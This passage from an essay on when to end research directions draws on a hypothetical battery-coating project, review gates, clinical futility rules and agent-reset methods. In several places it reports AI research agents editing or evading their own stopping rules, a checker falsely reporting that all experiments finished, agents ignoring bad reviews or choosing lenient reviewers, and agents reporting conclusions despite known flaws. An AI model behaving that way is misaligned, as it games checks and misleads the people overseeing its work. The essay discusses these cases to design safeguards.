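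The rule also has to specify which samples count. Earlier, the team discarded ten cracked dry samples as sensor faults, which would have let the direction pass at any threshold. Before making any samples, the team could instead calibrate the sensor, repair it if the calibration fails, and write down that every sample made on the day of the test will count.

Research agents need firmer barriers, because an agent with access to its project files can change the threshold, the exclusion criteria or the code that counts the cracks. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, a subagent could lift the ban on early writing, so the ban gave little protection. The agent should be able to read a stopping rule but not change it, and a separate program should check the result and control the remaining budget. That program should work from the original plan. In Lee and colleagues' example of the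 missing experiments, the agent's checker instead took its list from the faulty launch program and reported that everything had finished.

An agent can also get around a rule without editing it. A wrong direction has a 2 percent chance of passing the moisture test in a single try, but about a 34 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. The separate program therefore has to record every run and fix in advance how many the agent may use. The agent could also pick samples that rarely crack, and a person might have to catch this by checking how it made them.

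### When research doesn't fit the rule

A more basic objection is that new research has no reliable thresholds for stopping. A company can forecast the market share a valve needs, but a scientist may not know what result to expect even if the hypothesis is right. If dry samples crack in an unfamiliar pattern, a rigid rule might end the project just as it became interesting.

The answer depends on what the rule ends. The battery team's rule ends spending on the moisture explanation, but the team can still propose a study of the unfamiliar pattern. That study would have to compete on its merits with cooling and other uses of the money. This keeps the team from treating a surprising result as another reason to buy equipment for the old idea.

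When the team can't say what any result would mean, the only rule available is a limit on time or money. Like Jain and Vedam's cutoff, this limit can end attempts that were about to succeed. Without completion times from similar projects, the end of the budgeted period is better treated as a signal for a review than as an automatic stop.

Exceptions to a stopping rule are reasonable, as long as the people who want to continue don't grant them. A lab could require a written reason and the agreement of someone outside the project, and count how often it makes exceptions. If it overrides its rules every time, either the thresholds are wrong or the lab isn't applying them.

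### What the reviewer should see

An outside reviewer can judge a research direction more freely without knowing its history, but that history also contains evidence. In a search for one faulty part among 20, for example, ruling out ten parts makes the next test more likely to find the fault, so a reviewer who didn't know about those tests would underestimate the odds. The reviewer's file should include every test and its result, whether or not the result supported the hypothesis.

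A reviewer of the moisture idea needs the prediction the team wrote beforehand, the results for all the samples (including any it discarded), the sensor's calibration record, the cost of the next steps and the main alternatives. The reviewer doesn't need to know that a language model proposed the idea, that the team has worked on it for nine weeks, or what the chamber cost. The file should include the chamber's resale value, because the lab can still recover that money.

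Leaving out past spending matters for human reviewers because it influences outsiders too, as it did with Acme's plane. For AI reviewers, the text itself may be the greater danger. Xiao and Yu's results suggest that three weeks of notes arguing for moisture could influence a reviewing model even if it were told that it hadn't written them.

Whoever assembles the file can still bias the reviewer. An agent that believes moisture causes the cracking might describe the cracked dry samples as "sensor anomalies" or leave them out, so the reviewer should be able to open the raw data. Even the raw data will lack anything nobody measured, such as how fast the battery team's samples cooled. A reviewer who knows coatings is more likely to ask about the cooling rate than one who knows only statistics.

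The strongest objection to outside reviewers is that they know too little about the project, and the management experiments do little to address it. The valve case included everything a newcomer needed, such as forecasts and the cash value of stopping. In a laboratory, much of what matters is known only to the team, such as how often the humidity sensor drifts. A reviewer who doesn't know this may treat the cracked dry samples as decisive and end a direction that still has a 40 percent chance of success.

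Logplan's role in Denver suggests a compromise in which the reviewer is a specialist from the same field who has not worked on the project. The reviewer could send the team factual questions and get written answers before making a recommendation. This would provide some of the team's knowledge without a meeting where the team argues for its idea. Small fields have few such specialists, and many of them will be the team's friends or competitors.

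### Using one AI model to check another

A lab with no spare specialist could ask a language model to review the direction. The model that proposed it is the weakest option, because the errors behind the suggestion may also lead the model to approve it. Models may also prefer their own work, as they did in Epoch AI's test.

A different model helps as a reviewer only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large and accurate models made similar errors even when they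 shared neither.

Some of that agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people, but it still limits what a second model can add. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly questions with known answers, so the size of the problem for current models and research directions is uncertain.

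A second AI reviewer adds less when it tends to miss the same flawed directions as the first. Suppose each of two reviewers objects to 60 percent of flawed directions. If their errors are independent, at least one will object to 84 percent. But if the second objects to only a fifth of the flawed directions that the first let through, the total is 68 percent, and the second review adds 8 percentage points instead of 24.

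More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If two reviewers each object to 20 percent of sound directions and their errors are independent, a lab that stops whenever either objects will end 36 percent of its sound directions. The lab could instead ask a person when one reviewer objects and stop automatically only when both do. Both would object to 4 percent of sound directions, but also to only 36 percent of flawed ones.

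A lab can partly test AI reviewers before relying on them by giving them old projects whose outcomes it knows, with those outcomes removed, and counting how many flawed and sound directions each model rejects. The projects should be too recent or too obscure for the models to have learned the outcomes in training. The lab should also check whether two reviewers miss the same flawed projects, since overall accuracy doesn't show this. If all the available models miss the same ones, a person or a physical test could add more than another model.

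The lab also has to choose the reviewer in advance. Otherwise an agent may rely on the most lenient reviewer and carry on despite bad reviews, as both agents did in the shadow evaluations. If the battery team uses an AI reviewer, it should decide beforehand which model to ask and what will happen if that model objects, such as a freeze on moisture spending until an outside coatings specialist has looked at the data.

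## When to hold reviews and what they should test

A lab that has written a stopping rule and found a reviewer still has to decide when to hold reviews and what each one should examine. Companies that develop new products have faced the same decisions for decades, and many use Stage-Gate, a method that the management researcher Robert Cooper developed.

### Releasing money one stage at a time

Cooper's method divides a project into stages, usually four to six, with a decision point called a gate before each one. According to *The Stage-Gate® Product Innovation System*, the senior managers who own the resources for the next stage decide at each gate. The team gives them a summary of what it learned in the previous stage, and they judge the project against fixed criteria, such as technical feasibility and the balance of reward and risk. Stage-Gate, the company that sells the method, says managers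 who approve a project should release resources for the next stage only and set the date of the next gate.

A gate review can end in "go" or "kill", but *Best Practices in the Idea-to-Launch Process and Its Governance* (Cooper and Edgett, 2012) also lists "hold" (good project, wrong time), "recycle" (the team must redo inadequate work) and "conditional go". These options are sensible, but a weak project could receive several of them without anyone deciding whether to end it.

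Cooper distinguishes gates from milestones, which only check whether a project is on time and within budget. To judge whether a project is still a good investment, Cooper divides its expected value by the person-days still needed to finish it. This ratio rises as the remaining work shrinks. A result worth 12 weeks of work has a ratio of 2 when six weeks remain and 12 when one week remains, even if the team has learned nothing new. Most projects will therefore pass late gates, and should, so the most important test has to come early.

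### Do gates stop weak projects?

The most detailed experiment on gates is Schmidt (1996), *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, a dissertation supervised by Roger Calantone. Schmidt and Calantone published a journal article on the subject in 2002. In the dissertation's experiment, 285 business people managed the development of a car sensor. Top management required a profit and a market share of at least 30 percent. At three gates, everyone received the same worsening figures:

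| | First gate | Second gate | Third gate, after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% (forecast) | 24% (forecast) | 19% (actual) |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | −$1.5 million |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.675 million | $15.675 million |
| Cost of continuing | $3.175 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |

At the first gate, 84.4 percent of those who had chosen the product themselves voted to continue, compared with 69.4 percent of the others. At the second gate, only about 36 percent of all participants voted to continue, and having chosen the product no longer made a significant difference. Participants still favoured highly innovative products, with 43.3 percent voting to continue them, compared with 29.6 percent for the others.

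Everyone voted at all three gates, even after voting to stop. A real project would have to pass the first two gates before the company spent the $12 million, the largest expense, so at most 36 percent of projects would have got that far. The first gate stopped few projects, but continuing there was defensible because the product still looked profitable and had narrowly missed its target. Nobody managed a product with improving prospects, so the experiment can't show how often gates end good projects.

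Schmidt also told half the participants that the figures came from sales staff whose past forecasts had been very unreliable, and the other half that they came from respected research firms with a good record. This made no difference to their commitment. People at a gate may also pay little attention to how accurate an AI system's past forecasts were.

Gates seem to work less well inside organizations. *Stage-Gate Escalation* examined the former phone maker Sony Ericsson. Early in a project, so much was uncertain that nobody could disprove the business case. Better information arrived later, but by then people were focused on finishing and were discouraged from updating the case. When someone did revise it downwards, the extra attention from the rest of the company appears to have made cancellation less likely. The paper found similar patterns at a second company.

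Releasing money in stages does not solve this problem. Venture capital firms fund start-ups in rounds and have strong reasons to drop the bad ones. Yet in *Throwing good money after bad*, Guler (2007) found that American firms became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, even though expected returns were falling. Guler suggests internal politics and pressure from co-investors as possible reasons. A lab with an outside collaborator could face the same pressure at its later gates.

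Cooper and Edgett's survey of 211 businesses is more favourable to gates. It found that 85 percent of the best performers used written go/kill criteria, compared with about a quarter of the worst. But the businesses rated their own performance, and well-run companies may just be better at paperwork. Cooper and Edgett also lead a company that sells the method, which makes the survey's less flattering results more convincing. In about half of the businesses, gate meetings served mainly to update people and did not produce decisions.

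Staff at ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, can shorten, extend or end the projects it funds. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that staff changed projects often and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects with cuts to their time or budget were less likely to produce short-term results than projects of a similar final size that had no cuts. This suggests that staff cut the weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work.

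The main objection to gates is that they can end unusual projects too early. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) argues that strict criteria can make a project inflexible and stop the team from learning. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) draws on work by Gustavo Manso to argue that strict rules for ending projects suit the improvement of known technology, while a search for something new needs patience with early failures.

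For a new research direction, a review gate can test the premise and tolerate poor early performance. For example, if the premise is that moisture causes a coating to crack, cracks in dry samples are strong evidence against it, while a first coating that is uneven and hard to make is little evidence either way. Ordinary progress meetings can easily leave too little time for examining the premise. In the quarterly reviews that ARPA-E (2024) describes to its grant holders, milestones that are due or overdue take up most of the meeting, and possible changes of direction come under the last item.

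### Futility analysis in clinical trials

Medical researchers use a more exact kind of gate. Partway through a large trial, they may carry out a futility analysis to check whether the trial still has a realistic chance of meeting its objective. They set the boundary for stopping beforehand. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, a good boundary is likely to stop the trial if the treatment doesn't work and unlikely to stop it if it does.

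The protocol *Personal innovative approach in radiation therapy of lung cancer* sets a simple boundary for reconsidering a trial. The trial tests a way of steering radiation away from the parts of the lung that work best. Its designers hope that at least 84 percent of patients will avoid lung damage, against a comparison rate of 75 percent. An independent committee reviews the results once 50 patients have had the new treatment and at least six months of follow-up. If fewer than 35 of them have avoided damage, the researchers will consider changing or stopping the trial.

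If the true rate is 84 percent, a result that bad has only a 0.4 percent chance of occurring, so a good treatment would almost never cross the boundary. But if the true rate is 75 percent, the chance is still only 16 percent. The review would miss about five out of six such treatments, because 50 patients are too few to distinguish the two rates reliably.

Waiting for more data makes a review more useful. *An investigation of the impact of futility analysis in publicly funded trials* applied futility rules to past trials with known outcomes. The rules stopped a trial if its conditional power, the chance of ending with a significant result given the data so far, fell below a cutoff. With data from half of the patients, none of 29 trials would have stopped, even with a cutoff of 40 percent. With data from 70 percent of the patients, a cutoff of 30 percent would have stopped 11 of 24 trials,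 and none of those 11 succeeded. But by then the trials had recruited most of their patients.

Trials also separate those who see the interim results from those running the study. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a protocol guideline, asks researchers to state in the protocol who will see those results and who will make the final decision to stop. In one British trial, *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, the monitoring committee must approve the boundaries before it sees which treatment each group received. The protocol for *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy* lets investigators overrule their committee, but they must explain why in writing.

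Practice is looser than these protocols suggest. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that only nine of 52 reports on trials stopped for futility gave a pre-set guideline or boundary as a reason. It also found that many of the decisions looked reasonable if future patients would resemble the patients so far, but conditional power was often too high to justify stopping if the researchers' original expectations were still credible.

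The battery team would face the same disagreement. Someone who trusts the results from the cracked dry samples will expect more dry samples to crack, while someone who trusts the moisture theory will expect later results to offset a bad batch. The team should therefore decide before the review how much weight to give the original theory.

An experiment can also become futile while its premise is still plausible. In *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility*, Ellenberg and Shaw describe a Covid-19 trial of drugs against blood clots in which too few patients had the medical events that the trial was counting. Similarly, the battery team can't compare wet and dry samples if hardly any crack in either group. A review should check both which answer looks likely and whether the experiment can still answer its question.

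### How often to hold a review

Frequent reviews use up working time, and rare reviews let a team spend longer on a flawed direction. The best interval depends on four quantities:

- *T* is the number of working days between reviews.
- *C* is the cost of a review, in days of work.
- *λ* is the rate at which fatal flaws arise, per day.
- *d* is the probability that a review ends a flawed direction.

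Reviews cost *C*/*T* per day. A flaw arises, on average, halfway between two reviews, so the team loses *T*/2 days before the next one. If that review fails to end the direction, the team loses another *T* days, and so on. It takes 1/*d* reviews on average to end a flawed direction, so the expected loss from each flaw is

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

Multiplying this by the rate of flaws and adding the cost of reviews gives the total loss per day:

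*C*/*T* + *λT*(1/*d* − 1/2)

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval with the smallest loss:

*T*\* = √(*C* / (*λ*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

Suppose a review costs half a day and a fatal flaw arises once every 50 days on average. If reviews always end flawed directions (*d* = 1), the team should hold one every 7.1 days, and it will lose about 14 percent of its time to reviews and wasted work. If reviews end only half of the flawed directions they examine (*d* = 0.5), it should hold one every 4.1 days and will lose about 24 percent. Rough estimates are good enough, because doubling the best interval raises the loss by only a quarter.

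With *d* = 1, the formula reduces to √(2*C*/*λ*), which Young derived in 1974 for computers that save copies of their work in case they crash. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) shows that the average loss of half an interval does not depend on how the failures are distributed over time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes that, at the best interval, the time spent saving copies equals the work time lost to failures. The two terms above are also equal at the best interval.

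Research needs the extra quantity *d* because a flawed direction, unlike a crashed computer, can look healthy. The formula also assumes that flaws are rare within one interval, that all work done after a flaw appears is lost, and that each review has the same chance of ending a flawed direction. The last assumption fails if every review uses the same faulty checklist.

The formula also leaves out the time lost when a review ends a sound direction by mistake. If this happens in 5 percent of reviews of sound directions, and each mistake loses 20 days, a review uses an average of 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 days. The best interval at *d* = 1 then rises from 7.1 to 12.2 days. A lab whose reviewers are quick to stop directions should therefore hold fewer reviews.

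Reviews also need new evidence. Saxena and colleagues find that when errors take very long to show up, a computer should wait at least as long between saved copies as it takes to detect an error. Similarly, if new samples take two weeks to make, a review of the cracking after one week will find nothing new.

The probability *d* is the chance that reviewers see the flaw multiplied by the chance that someone then acts on it. If reviewers see 80 percent of flaws and the lab acts on half of those, *d* is 0.4 and the smallest possible loss is 28 percent of the team's time. If the lab acts on all of them, *d* is 0.8 and the loss falls to 17 percent, even though the best interval between reviews lengthens from 3.5 to 5.8 days. Many AI agents have more trouble acting on flaws than seeing them. In most of the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent found a serious flaw and reported its conclusion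 anyway.

Faster AI work raises *λ*. Suppose an assistant lets the team do five days' work in one, with the same number of flaws per unit of work. Flaws then arise every 10 days instead of every 50, and at *d* = 1 the best interval between reviews falls from 7.1 to 3.2 days. The team now does more than twice as much work between reviews, and it loses 32 percent of its time instead of 14 percent because a review still takes half a day. If reviews also became five times faster, the loss would stay at 14 percent. A lab that speeds up its research with AI therefore has good reason to shorten its reviews. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, one company in Cooper and Edgett's article, cut its gate documents from 90 pages to fewer than five.

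### A twelve-week project

The formula describes flaws that arise during the work, but a false premise is there from the first day. The best protection is to start with the easiest test that could refute it. Suppose the battery team starts again with 12 weeks. It hasn't bought the dry chamber, and an AI agent will analyse the data and draft the reports. The project depends on three assumptions: that moisture causes the cracking, that the lab's ordinary workroom can get dry enough to prevent it, and that the improved coating survives repeated charging.

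The team can test the first assumption within a week by making 20 dry samples in a borrowed glove box, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. It plans three gates and writes down the thresholds before making any samples.

| | Gate 1, end of week 1 | Gate 2, end of week 4 | Gate 3, end of week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 20 samples made in the glove box | 40 samples made in the workroom with rented dehumidifiers | 30 uncracked samples after 200 charges |
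| Continue only if | 5 or fewer crack | 12 or fewer crack | 24 or more are still uncracked |
| Who decides | A coatings specialist from another group | The same specialist | The lab manager, using counts by a technician who doesn't know the theory |
| What a "go" releases | Weeks 2 to 4, with no new equipment | Weeks 5 to 8 and money for a dry chamber | Weeks 9 to 12, for a repeat batch and the write-up |

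The agent can read the thresholds but can't change them or release money. Each gate tests the assumption that the next stage depends on, so the team buys the chamber only after drying has worked in the actual workroom. If the project fails a gate, the remaining weeks can go to the cooling explanation.

To estimate how much work the gates save, imagine 100 projects like this one. Moisture is the wrong explanation in 60, the workroom can't get dry enough in another 10, the coating fails after charging in 6, and the remaining 24 succeed if they run to the end. Suppose each gate ends 90 percent of the projects where an assumption tested so far is false, and mistakenly ends 5 percent of the others. Each review takes half a day, and a success is worth 30 weeks of work.

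| Per 100 projects | No gates | Gate 1 only | All three gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks spent on directions that could not succeed | 912 | 309 | 170 |
| Good projects ended by mistake | 0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Successes | 24 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| Total weeks, including reviews | 1,200 | 594 | 449 |
| Value of successes minus total weeks | −480 | +90 | +168 |

Without gates, these projects cost more than they are worth. The first gate produces most of the improvement because it comes when almost nothing has been spent and tests the assumption most likely to be false. Later gates help less because they catch fewer bad projects and end more good ones. They would do more harm than good if they only retested the first assumption. The "no gates" column is an extreme case because some teams would quit without being told to.

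These gates are further apart than the 7.1 days in the earlier calculation because the team has to wait for samples. Other flaws, such as faulty analysis code or a new rule for excluding samples, can arise at any time. The team could look for those in a half-day check every seven working days, comparing its work with the original plan. Between checks, it could use what Cooper calls red flags, conditions that the project leader must report immediately. A drifting humidity sensor would be one.

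### Signs that a gate is failing

A gate that passes everything is the easiest failure to notice, although a short run of passes proves little. Suppose a third of a lab's directions are flawed and its gate should end half of those. Even if it never ends a sound direction, it should stop one project in six. Such a gate would still pass ten projects in a row 16 percent of the time, but twenty in a row less than 3 percent. After twenty straight passes, the lab should check whether its thresholds are too easy to meet or whether someone keeps overruling them. In the twelve-week example, overruling half of all decisions to stop would turn the gain of 168 weeks into a loss of about 32.

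Some gates fail because people change the criteria after seeing the results. One company Cooper and Edgett studied judged its business units by their revenue from new products. One unit then counted as new "anything requiring an engineering drawing", which covered nearly everything it sold. The battery team could do the same by deciding in week four that hairline cracks don't count. Some changes are legitimate, because a threshold can rest on a mistaken assumption. The lab can allow for these by dating every version of the criteria and applying a new version only to samples the team has not yet made.

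A failing gate can also produce careful, honest-looking revisions. In the shadow evaluations, the two agents answered fifteen rounds of bad reviews by narrowing their claims, and neither started over. The battery team might similarly retreat from "moisture causes the cracking" to "moisture contributes to edge cracks in some batches". The second claim is more likely to be true, so it looks like an improvement, but it is much less useful.

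The remedy is to re-estimate the project's value whenever its claim changes. The original claim had a 40 percent chance of being right and an expected value of 12 weeks of work. If the narrower claim is worth 5 weeks if right and has an 80 percent chance of being right, its expected value is 4 weeks. With 5 weeks of work remaining, the narrower project is not worth continuing, although the original was.

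## Fresh contexts and parallel attempts for AI agents

After a gate ends a research direction, the same people usually start the next one, and they remember the old one. If the battery team switches from moisture to cooling, it can't forget nine weeks of arguing about humidity. With an AI agent, software can delete the record of past reasoning, keep the files, and run several copies from the same point. It can also save the abandoned project and reopen it later, which makes it easier to recover a good direction the team dropped too early.

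An agent keeps three kinds of records. The chat history holds its instructions, its reasoning and the results it has seen. The workspace is its folder of code, data and drafts. Notes are short records it writes for later use, often as files in the workspace. A reset can clear only some of these, and the records it clears determine which early errors it can remove.

### Why identical agents end up in different places

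In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly edit a program, run it and submit it for a score. Eight runs of the same agent on one programming-contest problem levelled off at best scores between 68.3 and 100. The gaps between runs stayed wide even after much more spending.

To see what the agents were trying, the researchers sampled up to 51 submissions from each run. A language model rewrote each one as a description of its method, so that submissions would not seem similar just because their code looked alike. The model then judged which of two submissions was closer in approach to a third. The researchers used thousands of these judgments to draw maps that place similar methods close together. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85 percent of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing and 56 percent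 for predictions based only on which run each submission came from.

On these maps, most runs stayed in one region, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. On one task, the two best runs shared a basin and all the others were in a different one.

An agent with a good approach should refine it, so staying in one region isn't necessarily a fault. The unequal scores are better evidence of a problem because they show that some runs missed better solutions. The maps also depend on one language model, which wrote and compared the descriptions. On a job-scheduling task, the basins overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

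The runs stayed in their basins even though the agents' software regularly replaced long chat histories with summaries. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a related problem in an agent that ran for tens of hours. Even with summaries, it became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Restarting its session every hour while keeping its files intact helped.

### How fork-and-flush works

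Forking means copying a project so that several agents can continue it separately. Flushing means clearing the chat history while keeping the files. Cai and colleagues combined the two on a fixed schedule:

1. Four agents start with empty workspaces, and each spends about 6 percent of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until total spending reaches 33 percent.
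3. The software copies the leader's workspace to four agents with empty chat histories, and each spends about 6 percent. The highest scorer becomes the new leader, and the software drops the rest.
4. The new leader works alone until spending reaches 66 percent, when step 3 happens again. The last leader uses whatever remains.

On these figures, the surviving line of work gets about 46 percent of the budget, and the branches that the software drops use the other 54 percent. If four agents worked separately from the start and only the best result counted, the work behind that result would get 25 percent. A single run would get the whole budget.

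The researchers compared these three methods at equal budgets on 13 tasks, including packing shapes, shrinking an image classifier and locating a source of groundwater contamination from well readings. A run cost roughly $60 to $1,000. With scores rescaled to between 0 and 1, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four separate runs and 0.47 for a single run. It had the highest average on every task except a codebreaking one, where single runs solved about 155 of 200 puzzles and fork-and-flush solved about 145.

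The rescaling can make a tiny gain look large. The average rose only from 72.59 in single runs to 72.81 on a task about placing relay hubs, but from 23.7 to 57.5 on one contest problem, and both tasks count equally in the 0.78. On the groundwater task, which most resembles science, the average rose from 64.6 to 85.9.

A further experiment on 11 of the tasks separated the two parts of the method:

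| Average rescaled score | Chat history kept | Chat history cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One agent continues | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Four branches, best one kept | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Clearing the history raised the average in both rows, which fits Xiao and Yu's finding that a record of dead ends makes some models less likely to switch. But clearing it without forking lowered the score on 5 of the 11 tasks, and much of the average gain came from two tasks. In Jain and Vedam's software-repair test, starting a new conversation with the old files rescued none of 20 attempts.

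Forking lowers the risk because only one branch has to succeed. In a run on the shape-packing task, three of the four fresh agents stayed close to the leader's approach. The fourth agent's first submission was 43 times as far away on the map as a typical step, and that agent had the best score of the round. When the map was drawn a second way, the jump was 10 times a typical step, still more than twice the largest step in any single run.

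The fixed schedule replaced an earlier rule that forked only when progress stalled. In 15 of 25 runs under that rule, the budget ran out before the fork happened, partly because tiny improvements counted as progress and kept delaying it. A lab that reviews a direction only when progress stops could have the same problem. Like Station's commitment rule, the fixed schedule also gives each branch a protected period of work, though a much shorter one.

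### The score that chooses between branches

All 13 tasks had an automatic grader that gave identical work the same score. Fork-and-flush depends on such a grader, and most open-ended research has nothing like it.

Suppose a fresh agent has a 25 percent chance of leaving a flawed direction. With four independent agents, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 percent. If at least one leaves, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the agent with the best score is one that left. The project then escapes in about 62 percent of cases. Choosing an agent at random lowers this to 25 percent, the same as clearing one agent's history, but uses four times the compute. A score that favours the old direction can do worse than random choice. If it lowers the 90 percent chance to 20 percent, the project escapes in only 14 percent of cases.

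The battery project could easily have a score of that last kind, such as the difference in cracking between humid and dry samples. The branch that threw out the most cracked dry samples would then score highest, and a branch that switched to cooling would have no score until someone made new samples. AI reviewers could choose between the branches instead, if the lab picks the reviewers in advance.

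Even an accurate score can mislead if it is taken too early. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a Huawei research system that starts a new chat history at each break in the work. The agent chooses whether to continue from its current files or restore an earlier version, and whether to change direction. The developers replayed seven of these choices on one task, giving every alternative four hours. The agent's choice was the best or tied for best in five. In one of the other two, the agent had restored an earlier version and changed direction, and all three replays ended worse than they began. Yet in the original run the same choice led to a better result after 5.26 hours, so a four-hour comparison would have rejected it.

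Removing this mechanism for moving between stretches of work lowered the system's medal rate on 22 data-science competitions from 80.3 to 66.7 percent. It's unclear from this test how much of the drop came from losing the cleared history. When the agents were free to switch, they chose to continue in 469 of 561 recorded decisions.

### Returning to an earlier state

Clearing the chat history doesn't repair files the agent has already damaged. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the files and chat history together each time the agent calls its language model. If the agent judges that it is stuck, it can pick an earlier save and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and chat history from that save and adds the note to the history.

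In one task, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy images and then catalogue a set of files, including six deliberately broken ones that it had to leave unchanged. It ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote those six with valid images. An agent that carried on from there could not recreate the originals exactly. Restarting from scratch restored them but lost the finished repairs, and 26 attempts all failed. The agent with the rewind system returned to the moment before it ran the program, kept the repairs, chose the right mode and finished the task.

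On 82 software tasks, GPT-5.4 agents succeeded 62.2 percent of the time when they carried on, 78.0 percent when they restarted with notes on their earlier failures, and 87.8 percent when they could rewind. Each of 50 runs that had already failed was also continued in two ways. Rewinding rescued 30 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for carrying on with advice to try something different. The study set no limit on computing, so part of the advantage may come from longer runs.

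Removing one part of the system at a time gave these results:

| What the system restores or adds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files, chat history and a note | 87.8% |
| Files and a note, but not the chat history | 65.9% |
| Files and chat history, but no note | 51.2% |
| Chat history and a note, but not the files | 43.9% |

The last two versions did worse than never rewinding. Without a note, the agent can repeat its mistake. If its history is rewound but its files are not, the history describes a workspace that no longer exists. This mismatch may explain why keeping the files did so much harm here but none on average in fork-and-flush, where the new agents had no history to contradict what they found.

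Commercial tools already offer these choices. The rewind menu in Claude Code, a programming agent, can restore the code alone or the code and the conversation together, according to Anthropic. It misses some changes, such as edits by some helper agents. AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace, including messages to other services, and no software can reverse physical damage such as a cracked coating.

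In these tests, an automatic checker also alerted the agents to failures by reporting the first unmet requirement after each submission. A research agent may get no such signal, and without one it has no reason to rewind.

### Finding the cause before choosing the remedy

The fault behind a bad result may lie in the code, the experiment or the hypothesis, so an agent can't tell from the result alone how far back to go. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that makes an agent consider several causes before it acts.

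If an experiment produces no measurement, SAGE treats this as a fault in the code and repairs it. Otherwise a language model proposes three to five causes, cites evidence for each, and labels each a problem with the method or with the experimental design. A separate call to a model, with instructions to be sceptical, corrects the labels and rates how serious each cause is, from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then acts on the most serious one:

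| Severity | Problem with the method | Problem with the design |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local fix | Make a local fix |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Keep the hypothesis, revise the method | Change the measures or comparisons |
| 0.8 and above | Drop the hypothesis | Overhaul the experiment |

In one forecasting project, the program produced nothing because it had no working entry point. After SAGE repaired it, the forecast errors looked implausibly large, and a second diagnosis found a mistake in the formula used to measure them. An agent that stopped after the first diagnosis would have reported incorrect forecast errors.

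SAGE got usable measurements on 11 of 12 research topics. The same software with an ordinary written reflection in place of this diagnosis got them on 5. Two of the ordinary version's failures came from technical faults unrelated to the method. Without those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the ordinary version on 5 of 10. An AI judge gave SAGE's work 52.0 out of 100, compared with 24.8 for the ordinary version and 48.2 for AI-Scientist-v2, another automated research system. Three human reviewers ranked the systems in the same order on six machine-learning topics. The papers were still poor by conference standards, and the drafts scored 2 or 3 out of 10 in one round of review.

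Considering several causes seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Ma and colleagues report paper scores between 5 and 8 out of 10 for the full system, 3 to 7 when it proposed only one cause, and 0 to 6 with no diagnosis. They give only these ranges, and elsewhere they list a score of 4 for one of the full system's papers, which is below the range they report for it.

Most of the failures in this test were experiments that did not run or measured nothing, so the results provide little evidence about dropping a wrong idea. SAGE dropped its hypothesis on only two topics. One reason is a safeguard against quitting too early. If another judge is at least 60 percent confident that the measurements are valid, the system revises the method instead of dropping the hypothesis. This happened 11 times in the logged decisions.

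The safeguard protects honest negative results so that the agent can report them. But a valid measurement can also be the best reason to abandon an idea. If the battery team's agent tested dry samples properly and half of them cracked, the safeguard would have it keep the moisture hypothesis and revise the method. The agent might then publish a sound negative result without ever investigating cooling.

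### What survives a reset

The table compares the three systems with a fourth option, which is to give a new agent the original question and nothing else.

| | Files | Notes | Chat history | Hypothesis | Early errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork-and-flush | Kept | Kept if they are in the workspace | Cleared | Survives only through the files | Attachment to an approach that rests mainly on past reasoning |
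| AgentRewind | Restored to an earlier version | A note on the failed attempt added | Restored to an earlier point | Returns to what it was at that point | A harmful action or choice made after that point |
| SAGE | Changed where the diagnosis finds fault | A record of dropped hypotheses kept | Condensed into a summary for diagnosis | Kept unless the flaw seems fatal | Broken code, a poor measure and sometimes a wrong hypothesis |
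| New start from the question | Discarded | Discarded | Cleared | Discarded | Any error the model doesn't make again |

Some errors exist only in the chat history, so clearing it removes them. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent read that a shop offered free shipping on orders of 100 or more. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 in the shop's files. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relied on what it had read earlier and answered that shipping was not free. A fresh agent would have had to read the updated file.

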